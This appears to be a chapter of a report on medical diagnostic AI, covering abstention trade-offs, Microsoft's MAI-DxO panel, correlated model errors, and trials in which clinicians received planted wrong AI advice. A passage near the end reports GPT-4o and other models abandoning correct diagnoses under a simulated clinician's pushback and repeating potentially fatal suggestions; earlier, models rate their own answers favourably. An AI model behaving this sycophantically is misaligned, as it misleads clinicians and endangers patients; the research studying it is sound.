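Making a model abstain more is easy, for instance by telling it to hand over any case it is even slightly unsure about. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues warn against this and distinguish useful humility from "self-abasing hesitation". Whether a model hesitates too much depends on which cases it hands over and how busy the clinicians are.

In an invented set of 1,000 cases, an AI working alone would make 100 mistakes. A moderately cautious version hands over to a clinician 60% of the cases it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right. A very cautious version hands over 90% of the cases it would get wrong and 50% of those it would get right. As in the last section, an error counts as a loss of 100, and the clinician errs on 5% of the cases she sees. The last two columns show the total loss when each review adds 2 to the loss, and when she is busy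 and each review adds 10.

| Policy | Cases handed over | Errors the AI still makes | Loss if a review costs 2 | Loss if a review costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Moderately cautious | 150 | 40 | 5,050 | 6,250 |
| Very cautious | 540 | 10 | 4,780 | 9,100 |
| Hand over everything | 1,000 | 0 | 7,000 | 15,000 |

The very cautious version hands the clinician 390 more cases than the moderate one and avoids 30 more of the AI's errors. But she makes about 20 errors on those cases, so the net reduction is only about 10 errors. That is barely worth the extra work when she has time to spare, and clearly not worth it when she is busy.

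The very cautious version would probably do worse in practice than it does in the table. A clinician who gets a warning about more than half her cases may start ignoring them, and her error rate would then rise above 5%. Some patients also can't wait for a second opinion. If every alert about a possible torn aorta came with a request for a specialist's opinion, patients who really had one would wait in the same queue as everyone else.

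### Five doctors played by one model

A model that can't tell when it is wrong might still find the mistake if told to look for one. This is part of the idea behind MAI-DxO, the Microsoft system that diagnoses patients step by step. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how a single language model plays a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
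- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of tests are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

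Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. If the panel orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the panel was on the wrong track. A third model grades the final diagnosis.

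*Science* published a study of a newer version of MAI-DxO in October 2026. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the system solved 83% of the journal cases. Doctors solved 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and the internet. On records of emergency patients admitted to a US hospital, MAI-DxO was right in 80% of cases and doctors in 47%.

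The doctors in the comparison were general practitioners and general internists, but a specialist or a team of specialists would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's (IT之家, *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, 2026). The difference was also large on the emergency cases, where a generalist is a fairer comparison. But the journal cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one, because every patient in them has a condition to find.

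IT之家 also reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel added to it. The 2025 results, obtained with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, give an idea of how much a panel can add.

| Who diagnoses | Correct diagnoses | Average estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
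| MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel's cheaper configuration solved only about 4 more of the 304 cases than o3 alone, but cost less than a third as much. The most accurate configuration reduced missed diagnoses from about 65 to 44. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, so it seems to have helped most other models more than its cheaper configuration helped o3.

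### Whether the panel counts as independent opinions

If five doctors were each as accurate as o3 and made unrelated mistakes, at least three of them would be right in about 93% of cases. MAI-DxO's accuracy is well below that, as expected, because its five simulated doctors have the same training and the same notes, and two of them, Dr. Stewardship and Dr. Checklist, aren't meant to give a diagnosis. Only Dr. Challenger offers something like a second opinion. A clinician should count the panel's agreement as one opinion that has been through some revision.

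The revision can still be valuable, as a case in 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) shows. A patient had suffered falls, weak legs and easy bruising for months, along with bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's earlier stomach-bypass operation and a diet with little fruit. It suggested scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed.

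GPT-5 presumably had the relevant information about scurvy but settled on another explanation too early. A challenger can correct that kind of lapse even if it is the same model, much as a doctor may spot her own oversight when she rereads her notes. But if the model had learned something false about scurvy, Dr. Challenger would have had the same false information.

MAI-DxO's results also provide little evidence about whether it would hand over the right cases. The benchmark lets it ask questions, order tests or make a diagnosis, but not refer the patient to a human. It is supposed to commit to a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold, so its wrong diagnoses must generally have passed too. A hospital would want to know whether its stated certainty was lower for those diagnoses than for the correct ones.

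### How alike different models' mistakes are

A model from another company may provide a more independent check. Philipp and colleagues found some support for this when they compared how models graded the same answers. Four of five models rated their own answers more favorably than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B rated its own less favorably. In five of six comparisons, models also gave more favorable ratings to another model in the same family, by 4 to 12 points. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which rated Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers less favorably.

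This could happen without favoritism, because a model that has learned a false statement about a drug will put it in its answer and then mark that answer correct. Some models may also grade all answers leniently, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that. Whatever the reason, a check by the same model or a closely related one will tend to pass answers that an unrelated model would question.

Generous grading probably doesn't explain the MAI-DxO panel's high score, though the experiments invite the same criticism because the panel ran on o3 and o3 graded its diagnoses. Nori and colleagues had physicians regrade 56 of the panel's diagnoses and 56 of the human doctors'. The physicians disagreed with o3 on only five, and in four of those they thought o3 had been too strict.

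Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, though not on medical work in particular. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures, which suggests that a second model may become a less useful check as both improve.

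Doctorina and Kimi, which shared many misses, fit this pattern. Philipp and colleagues also tried letting models vote. They searched every group of three, five or seven among their seven better graders for the one that agreed best with the physicians. The best group had five models and scored 0.695 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.694. The group's true performance is probably a little lower, because they chose it on the same questions they used to score it. Shared errors may be one reason voting added so little, and another is that the other four models were worse than Gemini 3 Flash.

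### Mixing doctors and models

A model's mistakes may overlap less with a doctor's than with another model's. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, one model diagnoses 80 correctly and misses 20. A second model also gets 80 right but misses 15 of those 20. A doctor gets 60 right but misses 10 of those 20. Adding the second model would bring the right diagnosis into the discussion in 5 more cases, and adding the less accurate doctor would do so in 10 more.

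Zöller, Berger and colleagues found this kind of benefit in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). They combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, or groups of only one kind. The researchers attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors.

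Someone or something still has to choose between the answers. In the invented example, the doctor is right in 10 of the cases the model gets wrong, but wrong in 30 of the cases it gets right. If the group gave her opinion the same weight as the model's, it could easily do worse than the model alone. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the better ones available now should get more weight. How much a doctor would still add depends on whether she continues to catch mistakes the models share.

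Zöller and colleagues also combined the opinions by computer after the physicians had given theirs, so no physician had seen the models' answers. A doctor who reads the model's answer before forming her own view may repeat its mistakes, and the group would then lose much of the advantage of including her.

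## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong advice

Researchers who measure how often doctors repeat a machine's mistakes need mistakes to show them, but a good system makes too few for an hour-long experiment. Most researchers therefore write the wrong answers themselves or alter the system's output.

The measured harm from wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right alone, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The gap between correct and wrong advice is 25 points, but wrong advice made the doctors only 10 points worse than they were alone. The other 15 points are the benefit of correct advice. Neither figure shows whether a colleague's wrong opinion would have done the same harm. To test that, researchers have to give some doctors the same wrong advice and tell them it came from a colleague.

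Clinicians followed wrong computer readings long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

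### Wrong readings of X-rays and mammograms

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a proposed diagnosis. For each participant, six of the diagnoses were correct and two, chosen at random, were wrong. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but human experts had written all of it.

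Of the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted both. Of the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. Radiologists therefore rejected about half of the wrong diagnoses, and the other physicians rejected about 38%.

Whether that is good depends on how often they also rejected correct diagnoses. Accuracy was about 40 points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and about 38 points higher among the other physicians. So the radiologists must have rejected about 10% of the correct diagnoses, and the other physicians about 25%. Radiologists were therefore about 5 times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a correct one, while the other physicians were only about 1.5 times as likely. With a quarter of the advice wrong, roughly two thirds of the radiologists' rejections were justified, compared with a third of the other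 physicians'.

The study has no group without advice, so the gap of about 40 points combines the harm from wrong advice with the lack of help from correct advice. The scoring was also generous, because participants got credit for rejecting a wrong diagnosis even if the one they offered instead was wrong too. But they did the task online in about 15 minutes, with no patient at risk, and may have looked less carefully than they would at work. They were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones.

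Experience seems to have partly protected radiologists from wrong advice in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. They saw each scan alongside a category that an AI had supposedly chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

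| Readers | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced readers then got more than half of the scans wrong. No one read scans without a suggestion, so the readers might have made some of these errors anyway. The groups were also small. Sánchez treats simulated readings of this kind as a signal that needs following up, not as a demonstration that AI harms readers.

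Azra Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians from 13 US states evaluated cases of acute respiratory failure (Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*). Some of the AI predictions they saw were systematically biased, meaning that the model repeatedly made the same sort of mistake. When clinicians saw these predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided accuracy.

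AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 61.7% accuracy with biased predictions, which puts unaided accuracy at 73%. The biased model therefore led clinicians to get wrong about one in seven of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. This drop is serious but much smaller than those in the mammography table, and it is probably a better guide to the harm wrong advice does.

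Jabbour and colleagues also tested a popular remedy by showing some clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. This should have helped them notice when the model relied on the wrong thing. Their accuracy with biased predictions was 63.9%, about 2 points higher than without the highlighting, a difference that could easily be chance. The result supports Durán and Jongsma's doubts about explanation software, at least for this kind of highlighting. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against a flawed model. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues added that time pressure in real hospitals would probably make things worse.

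### The Lahore trial

Many hospitals hope that training will teach doctors when to distrust an AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, sponsored by Lahore University of Management Sciences, that recruited only doctors who already had such training.

The 44 physicians worked at several medical institutions in Pakistan and took part in person or by video in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their ordinary reference sources and, if they wanted, consult recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. For 22 of the physicians, all six recommendations were free of errors. For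 the other 22, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

Bihorac describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that grew worse during the day. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited the results of an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, although the physicians had received no electromyogram.

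According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the researchers wanted subtle errors that a trained doctor could identify. This one seems to fit, since the antibodies and the eyelids both pointed to the right disease, and a doctor who looked for the electromyogram in the case would have found that there wasn't one. The error is also realistic, because language models sometimes cite tests that nobody ordered.

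Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Participating physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was slightly larger for their top-ranked diagnosis, which was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

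These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they scored only about 62% on the three flawed ones, 23 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The drop was presumably larger among those who did, since a wrong recommendation could not mislead physicians who never opened it. Scores also varied more in the flawed group (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), as would happen if a wrong recommendation completely misled some physicians and left others unaffected.

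It would be a mistake to conclude that the course was useless. Everyone had taken it, as Bihorac points out, so we can't tell how untrained doctors would have done. They might have fallen for the ALS diagnosis more often. What the trial does show is that 20 hours of training left plenty of room for error. (A second Lahore trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried adding a behavioral nudge.)

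Nor does the trial show that doctors would be better off without the AI. As its entry in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* makes clear, it compared flawed advice with error-free advice and had no group without AI. Let R be the average score with right advice, W the score with wrong advice and U the score of doctors working unaided. Access to the advice helps on average as long as the share of wrong recommendations is below

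(R − U)/(R − W).

In the Lahore results, R is about 85% and W about 62%, but U is unknown. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4, doctors without AI scored 74% on a different set of cases. If the Lahore physicians would also have scored 74% alone, the advice would help until 47% of it was wrong. If they would have scored 83% alone, it would start doing harm once 8% of it was wrong. Almost any current system would stay within the first limit, but many would exceed the second on difficult cases, so the trial is consistent with quite different policies.

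### When patients' recoveries contradict the machine

The evidence against the ALS diagnosis was in the patient's notes. A doctor who uses an AI for months also gets evidence from what happens to her patients. Goldman's case for relying on track records assumes that people can learn from such evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments, with 223 physicians in total, to test whether doctors do this.

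In the first experiment, 105 physicians imagined that they were treating a rare disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. They saw 60 invented patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labeled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Patients had a 70% chance of recovering with the drug and a 20% chance without it, regardless of their label.

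At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug, which was 50. The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, was the same except that 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

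| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the unfavorable label would have harmed real patients. About 21 of the 30 patients with that label would have recovered if the physicians had treated them all, compared with about 14 at the treatment rate the physicians chose.

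A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with the favorable label and 17 with the unfavorable one. With so few patients, chance alone would make the recovery rates in the two groups differ by 15 points or more about three times in ten. A single physician therefore couldn't be sure the labels were wrong, and one who trusted them at the start could reasonably have kept doing so. But chance differences should favor either label equally often, so they can't explain why the average ratings were 18 points apart.

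The physicians' own choices may also have distorted the evidence they saw. Those who gave the drug to fewer patients with the unfavorable label tended to rate it lower for those patients, with a correlation of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. Vinas and colleagues suggest that the label led physicians to give fewer doses, so they saw fewer recoveries after treatment and came to think the drug worked less well. This explanation is plausible, but the design can't prove it.

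The second experiment looks worse for the physicians. Across the two labels, a typical physician had about 34 treated patients and 26 untreated ones, and about 70% of each group recovered. Comparing the groups would usually have shown a difference close to zero, yet the average ratings were 47 and 68.

The AI probably didn't cause that part of the mistake. In both experiments the average rating for patients with the favorable label was close to 70, which is the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that percentage without allowing for the patients who recovered untreated. As Vinas and colleagues note, people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and this happens without AI advice too. Since no group did the task without labels, only the difference of 20 points between the two ratings is clearly an effect of the AI's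 advice.

Vinas and colleagues concede that their results could reflect sensible deference instead of bias. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, because a classification is usually based on many more patients than one doctor will ever see. Here the disease and the drug were both invented, so the participants had no prior knowledge with which to question the label. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, and they probably assumed that it had. They were recruited through an online survey platform and described themselves as doctors. Vinas and colleagues still think that the ratings, at least, should have followed the evidence more closely, which seems fair for the second experiment.

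The results suggest that a hospital should not count on individual doctors to discover from experience that an AI is wrong. The hospital can detect this much more easily by pooling their records. Pooling the records of all 105 physicians in the first experiment would have given it about 2,800 treated patients with one label and 1,750 with the other. Chance would rarely make the recovery rates in groups that large differ by more than 3 points, so the labels' failure would have been obvious.

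### Whether a colleague's mistake would do as much harm

All these researchers call their findings automation bias or over-reliance on AI. Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, the Lahore physicians might have done just as badly if a senior neurologist had suggested ALS and mentioned an electromyogram. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody in it received the same errors from a human.

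Gaube and colleagues told physicians that advice came from either "CHEST-AI" or a Dr. S. Johnson, and that the adviser performed as well as experts in the field. The label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group of physicians. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it about as often. Doctors' stated opinions of an AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

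This is good evidence for the objection, but it is not conclusive. The margins of error were so wide that one label could have roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis and the study might not have reliably detected it. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so few of the participants probably had much experience of AI advice.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a similar result from a randomized experiment with internal medicine faculty. The physicians rated consultation advice from an AI as highly as advice from a human specialist, and they adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from. The similar adoption rates suggest that these doctors were no more inclined to follow advice because it came from an AI. They don't show whether the doctors could tell good recommendations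 from bad ones, which a doctor can fail to do with either kind of adviser.

Work by Vinas and colleagues offers some indirect evidence against special trust in machines as the cause. In 2025 they ran the same two experiments with members of the public, without explicitly presenting the labels as an AI's work, and got much the same results. If special trust in machines were the cause, we would also expect physicians who trusted AI more to follow the labels more. But in the first of the 2026 experiments, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this one was had a clear effect on how they used the drug. Vinas and colleagues reply that people may have automatic attitudes toward machines that a questionnaire doesn't pick up. That is possible, but they did not measure such attitudes.

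So Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that clinicians' mistakes have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. Part of the dispute is only about the term "automation bias", though, because its usual definition covers even a doctor who would have been equally careless with a colleague's advice. It is also hard to say how much scrutiny is enough. A physician who reads X-rays less well than the adviser should follow most of its advice, and will inevitably follow some that is wrong.

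The objection also leaves out some differences between machine and human advice that don't depend on how the advice is labelled. As Gaube and colleagues observe, physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can present its answer first and on every case. Software may therefore mislead doctors more often, even if each mistake is no more persuasive than a colleague's. A colleague is also easier to question. When a resident proposes ALS, Bihorac can ask which finding suggested it and what the resident makes of the drooping eyelids, and the answers usually show whether the resident had a good reason. A language model will answer such questions too, but it may well support one invented test with another.

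The dispute matters most for the choice of remedy. If doctors trusted machines too much, telling them how often machines are wrong would help. If they are bad at rejecting any wrong suggestion that comes with plausible reasons, they need practice in checking suggestions against the patient's notes, and more time to do it. The label experiments support the second remedy. In the Lahore case, the most useful habit would have been to look for the electromyogram, which would be equally useful for checking a neurologist's advice.

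### Planted errors and real ones

In these experiments the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. A quarter of it was wrong in Gaube's study, nearly a quarter in Dratsch's, and half in the group given flawed advice in the Lahore study. A high error rate makes the effect of an error easier to measure, but it does not measure how often doctors will encounter errors in practice. It might also make doctors more careful than usual if they notice that something is wrong with the system.

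*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports an experiment that used a real AI system's own mistakes rather than planted errors. Junior residents, senior residents and professors of ear medicine diagnosed images of the ear, first alone and then with the AI's answer. Across 1,300 assessments, the clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors on the second attempt and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI's main suggestion was correct, so it can't have misled them. In the other 13, the AI was wrong and the clinician changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one.

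Clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis after wrong advice in only 13 cases, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. They weren't necessarily much better at resisting wrong advice than the participants in the other studies. They disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments and rejected its answer in 104 of them, and their final diagnosis was correct in 33 of the 104. In up to 14 of these 33 cases, they may have reached the correct answer by switching to a third diagnosis, so they kept a correct initial diagnosis in 19 to 33 cases. Adding the 13 cases in which they gave one up, there were 32 to 46 cases in which the clinician started out right and the AI was wrong, and the clinician gave up the correct answer in 28% to 41% of them.

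Little is known about how clinicians respond to wrong advice when treating real patients. However, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, found no sign that doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's text in their notes.

In the ear study, rejecting good advice did more harm than accepting bad advice. When the AI's answer differed from their own, clinicians ended up right 96% of the time if they accepted it and 32% of the time if they rejected it. The professors rejected the AI's answer in about a third of their disagreements with it and were right in 11 of those 26 cases. The junior residents rejected it in a fifth of theirs and were right in 8 of 48. A warning that made the junior residents generally more suspicious of the AI would probably have made their diagnoses worse, because they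 were poor at telling which of its answers were wrong.

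## Experiments on the order and form of the advice

Some researchers have tried to help clinicians tell right advice from wrong by changing when and how the system presents it. They vary whether the clinician sees the advice before or after forming her own view, what explanation comes with it, and whether the screen flags doubtful answers. A good design should get her to accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice, or to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, rather than just make her more trusting or more suspicious overall.

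### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

A doctor who reads the AI's answer first may anchor on it, adjusting her view too little when she looks at the other evidence. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing doctors the AI's answer before and after they made their own assessment. The trial included 70 doctors in the United States, nearly all in internal medicine, and used a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working alongside a doctor.

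In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted a written case into the system and saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the doctor-first group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary references, then pasted in the case along with their answers. The system could then write a synthesis with a table marking each diagnosis as the doctor's, the AI's or both, and a short critique. Doctors in both groups could question the system before submitting their final answers.

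| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors in the doctor-first group, before seeing the AI's view | 75% |
| The same doctors afterward | 82% |
| Doctors in the AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). For the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 points (interval 1.1 to 16). The trial therefore provides no evidence that seeing the AI's answer first makes doctors less accurate, at least when the AI is this good.

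This experiment used the same cases and scoring as the earlier one, in which access to GPT-4 barely helped doctors. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the larger gain. That is plausible, but a facilitator also showed every participant how to paste in the whole case, and only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier experiment. No group used ordinary ChatGPT after the same demonstration, so we can't tell how much the synthesis contributed. The system also failed to display the synthesis in a tenth of the doctor-first cases.

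Since the doctor-first group answered twice, the trial also shows how often the AI's view made an answer worse. On a four-point scale for the diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12 cases, by a total of 13. Some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. Nobody planted errors in this trial, so the favorable balance reflects an AI that was seldom badly wrong, and the results don't show how well the doctors would have resisted seriously wrong advice.

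### When the AI copies the doctor

In the doctor-first group, the AI seems to have anchored on the doctor's answers, although its instructions were to analyze the case before considering them. Everett and colleagues checked this by comparing 29 of its analyses from each group with the three diagnoses that a doctor in the doctor-first group had listed for the same case. The AI's list included all three diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen any doctor's answers, and in 48% when it had.

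A doctor can easily mistake this kind of agreement for confirmation. If she has missed a torn aorta and gives the AI her own list of possible diagnoses (heart attack, acid reflux, pulmonary embolism), she may feel reassured to see all three on its list, even though it has mostly repeated what she wrote.

Newer models do this too, though some do it much less. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model saw the case alone, then with either an expert's notes or the notes of an imaginary clinician who had not thought of the right diagnosis. The misleading notes made the models include the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting showed no drop.

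The misleading notes also contained bad suggestions for what to do next. Of the suggestions that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues then had the simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o switched every time when it had the wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, and 97% of the time when it had the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. A switch by GPT-4o therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03 in favor of the clinician, which is almost no evidence that the clinician is right. In this respect, GPT-4o is very close to Goldman's non-discriminating reflector.

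GPT-5 with extended reasoning changed its diagnosis about 27% of the time when the clinician was right and 6% when the clinician was wrong. A change therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4, which makes it some evidence that the clinician was right. But the model kept its own wrong diagnosis nearly three times in four when given a good argument against it.

In tests on three models, clinicians' notes that began by admitting a lack of confidence no longer made the models abandon correct diagnoses, and the models still benefited from expert notes. Lopez and colleagues also recommend that clinicians using a model that conforms easily ask for its view before sharing their own.

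That advice seems to conflict with the usual recommendation that the doctor go first, but software could follow both. It could send the case to the model without the doctor's answers and hide the model's answer until she has recorded her own. The trial did not test this arrangement. The doctor's answers were not independent in the AI-first group, and the AI lost much of its independence in the doctor-first group. Keeping both independent would probably add little time, since the doctor-first group spent only about a minute longer on each case.

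### Four ways to present a diagnosis

The largest comparison of explanations comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study led from Columbia University and MIT that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, 623 people with no medical background looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI was right about 10 of the 12. Each person saw its answers in one of four forms:

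- the diagnosis with the AI's confidence and nothing else
- the diagnosis with a heat map of the areas that influenced it
- the diagnosis with similar photographs that had the same label
- the diagnosis with a written explanation by a language model

AI assistance raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how much accuracy changed when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The last column shows the share of AI answers that would have to be wrong for the AI to start doing more harm than good, calculated with the same formula as for the first Lahore trial.

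| Form of advice | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Share of wrong answers at which harm begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 37% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 38% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | 39% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 39% |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. The last column hardly changes between rows, so none of the explanations made people noticeably better at telling good advice from bad. The extra trust still raised average accuracy, because a person who always followed the AI would have scored 83%.

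The improvement was mostly on harmless moles, though, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Because half the photographs showed melanoma, an overall gain of 6 points implies a gain of only about 1 point on the melanomas. Learning not to worry about harmless moles is useful, but a missed melanoma does far more harm than a needless appointment.

### Doctors with the same AI

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians tried to name the skin disease in each photograph, choosing from hundreds of possibilities. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whatever the form of the advice. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors.

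The evidence for this is weak, because the physicians got only about one photograph in nine right, so their accuracy could hardly fall. In the same experiment, 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, so experience probably offers some protection. But an experiment with easier photographs would test this much better.

The figures also suggest that the physicians relied on the AI too little. The AI was right in about four fifths of the cases, but the physicians put the right disease first in only a third. With AI, the right disease was among their top three choices about 60% of the time. Many of them therefore seem to have added the AI's answer to their list without ranking it first.

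Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that the clinicians' accuracy rose most with the diagnosis alone, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with the written explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Specialists may respond differently. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points over the AI's diagnosis alone. This average gain doesn't show whether they rejected more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

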